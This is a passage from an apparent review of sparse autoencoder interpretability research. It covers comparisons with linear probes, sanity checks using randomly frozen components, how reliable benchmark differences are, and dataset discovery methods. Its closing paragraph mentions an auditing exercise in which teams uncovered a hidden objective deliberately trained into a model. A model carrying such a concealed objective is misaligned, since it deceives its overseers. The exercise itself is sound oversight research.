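The ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE latents, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent fit even the training data well. Combining several latents gave nearly perfect results on familiar prompts, but performance dropped more on unfamiliar ones than the ordinary probe's did. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

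One reason is that the SAE discards information. If $w$ is the direction a linear probe uses, its score for a hidden state $x$ splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

A probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ can't use what the reconstruction leaves out, and a weak feature can lie almost entirely in that remainder. The team's probes on Gemma Scope reconstructions had a lower AUC than ordinary probes, by 0.0009 on the training prompts and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The loss was therefore hard to see on the training prompts.

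After these and similar results from other groups, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several. Google DeepMind still released the larger Gemma Scope 2 suite at the end of 2025.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't what SAEs are for. Even if an SAE decomposed every hidden state perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary one. On this view, a negative result is weak evidence about how good the dictionary is.

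Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones the classifier may use. For example, a classifier trained to recognise doctors from biographies in which every doctor is a man may learn to detect men instead. Someone with an SAE can switch off the latents about gender without collecting labelled examples of gender. Ordinary probing can't easily do this, because nothing in the training data separates the two concepts. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well in his own version of this task, so the task was easier than he had thought, but he still thinks the argument for the method is sound.

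Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied that the team changed direction because of many results, including failures at other tasks and problems such as absorption. He would have accepted SAE probes that performed nearly as well as ordinary ones. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs lacked the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs failed to learn it.

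A commenter on the post suggested that the model might have its own concept that nearly matches what people call harmful intent but differs in edge cases. A supervised probe would fit the human definition because its labels follow that definition, while an SAE might find the model's version. The latent would then do worse on the benchmark but reflect the model's own concept more accurately. The commenter proposed testing which method better predicts what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

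Classification is an indirect test of a dictionary, as Marks says, but it is much closer to the goal of a researcher who wants to know whether a checkpoint represents capitals. The commenter's point matters here too, because a model early in training may have a concept like "famous city" where a person expects "capital".

### Several concepts at once

All of these tests examine one concept at a time or a few facts about one entity. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses about 380,000 generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter to compare supervised probes with several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each value of a concept, such as past tense, they looked for the latent whose activation correlated with it most strongly.

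The probes correlated more strongly with the correct labels than the best latents did, usually by a wide margin. This held until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9, for instance when nearly all sentences about science were also positive. The data then has too few examples that distinguish the labelled concept from the other one. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, was much less affected by such correlations.

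Most latents responded to only one concept, but concepts were split across multiple latents, as in the Gemma Scope SAEs. It took about ten latents to predict a concept as well as possible.

Mueller and colleagues then raised the best latent for each concept to five times its highest activation. With classifiers on the last layer, they measured the change in the target and in the other concepts, and calculated

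$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{changes in unrelated concepts}|}$$

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. At 0.25, the unrelated concepts together change four times as much as the target. That total covers seven to nine values, depending on the target, so each changes about half as much as the target on average. Editing the model with a latent that responds to only one concept can therefore still affect several.

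Such a strong edit may exaggerate the side effects. The latents that best detect a concept are also often not the ones that best control it, as the agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* found too. Mueller and colleagues did not edit the model along the supervised probes' directions, so their results don't show whether those edits would be more selective.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether high benchmark scores require an SAE to learn much at all. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

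- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so what activates each latent is largely fixed in advance. The decoder and the activation thresholds still learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

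The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the smallest difference between two single scores that Chanin would treat as reliable.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | – |
| Automatic interpretation (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.016 |
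| Classification with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| *RAVEL* (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 | 0.004 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these benchmarks are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the benchmarks, not judging SAEs.

The closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are less random than the name suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ the direction of a real feature, perpendicular to $r$. The latent is allowed to move to

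$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, far above chance. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, and it is not surprising that its labels score well.

The frozen decoder's classification result is also simple to explain, since classification uses only the latents' activations, which come from an encoder that was trained normally.

The frozen encoder did surprisingly well. About 30% of its latents had interpretation scores above 0.7, and its best latents classified text with 65% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Suppose, as a simplification, that each latent were active on a random half of all texts. With 14 test sentences, 7 of them about capitals, four or five of the 73,728 latents would be active on exactly those 7. With 30 sentences there would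 almost certainly be none. Anyone who searches a dictionary for a capitals latent should therefore test it on new examples.

*RAVEL*, by contrast, does distinguish learned directions from random ones. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. The SAE with a frozen decoder exceeds that score by only a third to a half as much as the ordinary SAE does, and the gap between the two SAEs is many times the smallest reliable difference.

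Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3) despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

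The number of active features in this data is 20% of the number of dimensions, which is higher than SAEs usually find in a language model. For the active latents in the Gemma SAEs, the figure is 3% to 14%. The exact recovery rates may not carry over to language models, but the bias towards common features is consistent with the poor reproducibility of rare latents across seeds.

### Which benchmark differences to trust

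Chanin calculated the smallest reliable differences by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores. For classification with one latent, this threshold is 0.035 on the original five datasets and 0.004 on the 113 tasks. The gap of 0.05 between the ordinary SAE and the frozen encoder on the five datasets is therefore probably real.

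These thresholds account only for noise in the evaluation, and retraining the SAE adds more. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores for every SAE. Only seven of the scores showed differences between the designs beyond what chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different design scored best with each seed.

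Chanin also used artificial data with known features to check whether the scores measure the right thing. Classification scores generally rose with the share of features an SAE had recovered. The spurious correlation removal test did badly, giving a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This test automates the kind of edit Marks described, in which gender is removed from a classifier for professions. SAEs may still be good at such edits, but this score is not good evidence either way.

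### Concepts nobody named in advance

The main argument for SAEs is still that they can discover concepts nobody specified in advance. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda agreed that finding unexpected concepts remains a promising use, but noted that people had originally also hoped for a complete and clear decomposition.

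SAEs can help find errors in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before comparing the probes, so the SAE indirectly helped the ordinary probe reach its near-perfect score.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for full stops could separate text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often. They later found the same pattern without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE was considerably easier to use because its latents already had labels. They also expect the ordinary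 method to fail when the accidental pattern is only the second or third most important one.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for discovery. Its co-authors include Smith and Nanda, who also helped write the negative results. The method runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B and records which of an SAE's 65,536 latents activate anywhere in it. It then compares two collections of documents by finding the latents whose frequency differs most between them.

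Jiang and colleagues used this to compare answers from Grok-4 with answers to the same prompts from nine other models. Grok-4 appeared, from the latents, to point out ambiguities in a question more often, and a language model that checked every answer confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points. As a baseline, they had a language model read the answers and propose differences. The differences proposed using the SAE were better supported in this comparison, and producing them took about 3.5 million tokens instead of more than 25 million. In two other comparisons, the SAE method used about half as many tokens as the baselines. These token counts don't include the compute used to train the SAE, which already existed.

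The method can also look for pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly. If latents $i$ and $j$ are active in shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the documents, and both are active in a share $p_{ij}$, the strength of the association is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\left(p_{ij} / (p_i\,p_j)\right)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

This score is 0 if two latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Two latents that are each active in 1% of documents, and together in 0.8%, score 0.91. Jiang and colleagues kept high-scoring pairs whose labels had little to do with each other, which excluded obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

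In one test, researchers hid a few artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. The SAE recovered the patterns, but a language model that read the same documents found some of them only occasionally, depending on the order of the documents.

In the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, the method linked mathematics in the prompts with hope in the responses, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to produce this sentence, even in answer to some programming questions that had several parts and mentioned a character. The language-model baseline did not find this pattern. A simple count of repeated phrases would probably have found the sentence, but not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

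These successes are discoveries about a collection of text, made with an SAE from a model that only reads the text. They are weaker evidence that latents reveal how a model works internally. Auditing a model tests that more directly. Marks and his colleagues ran an exercise in which teams had to discover a hidden objective that others had trained into a model. SAE-based techniques at first seemed the best approach, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools is easier than he had realised. He also attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to unexpected discoveries. He expects more from cases like that of the doctors, where people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolates it.
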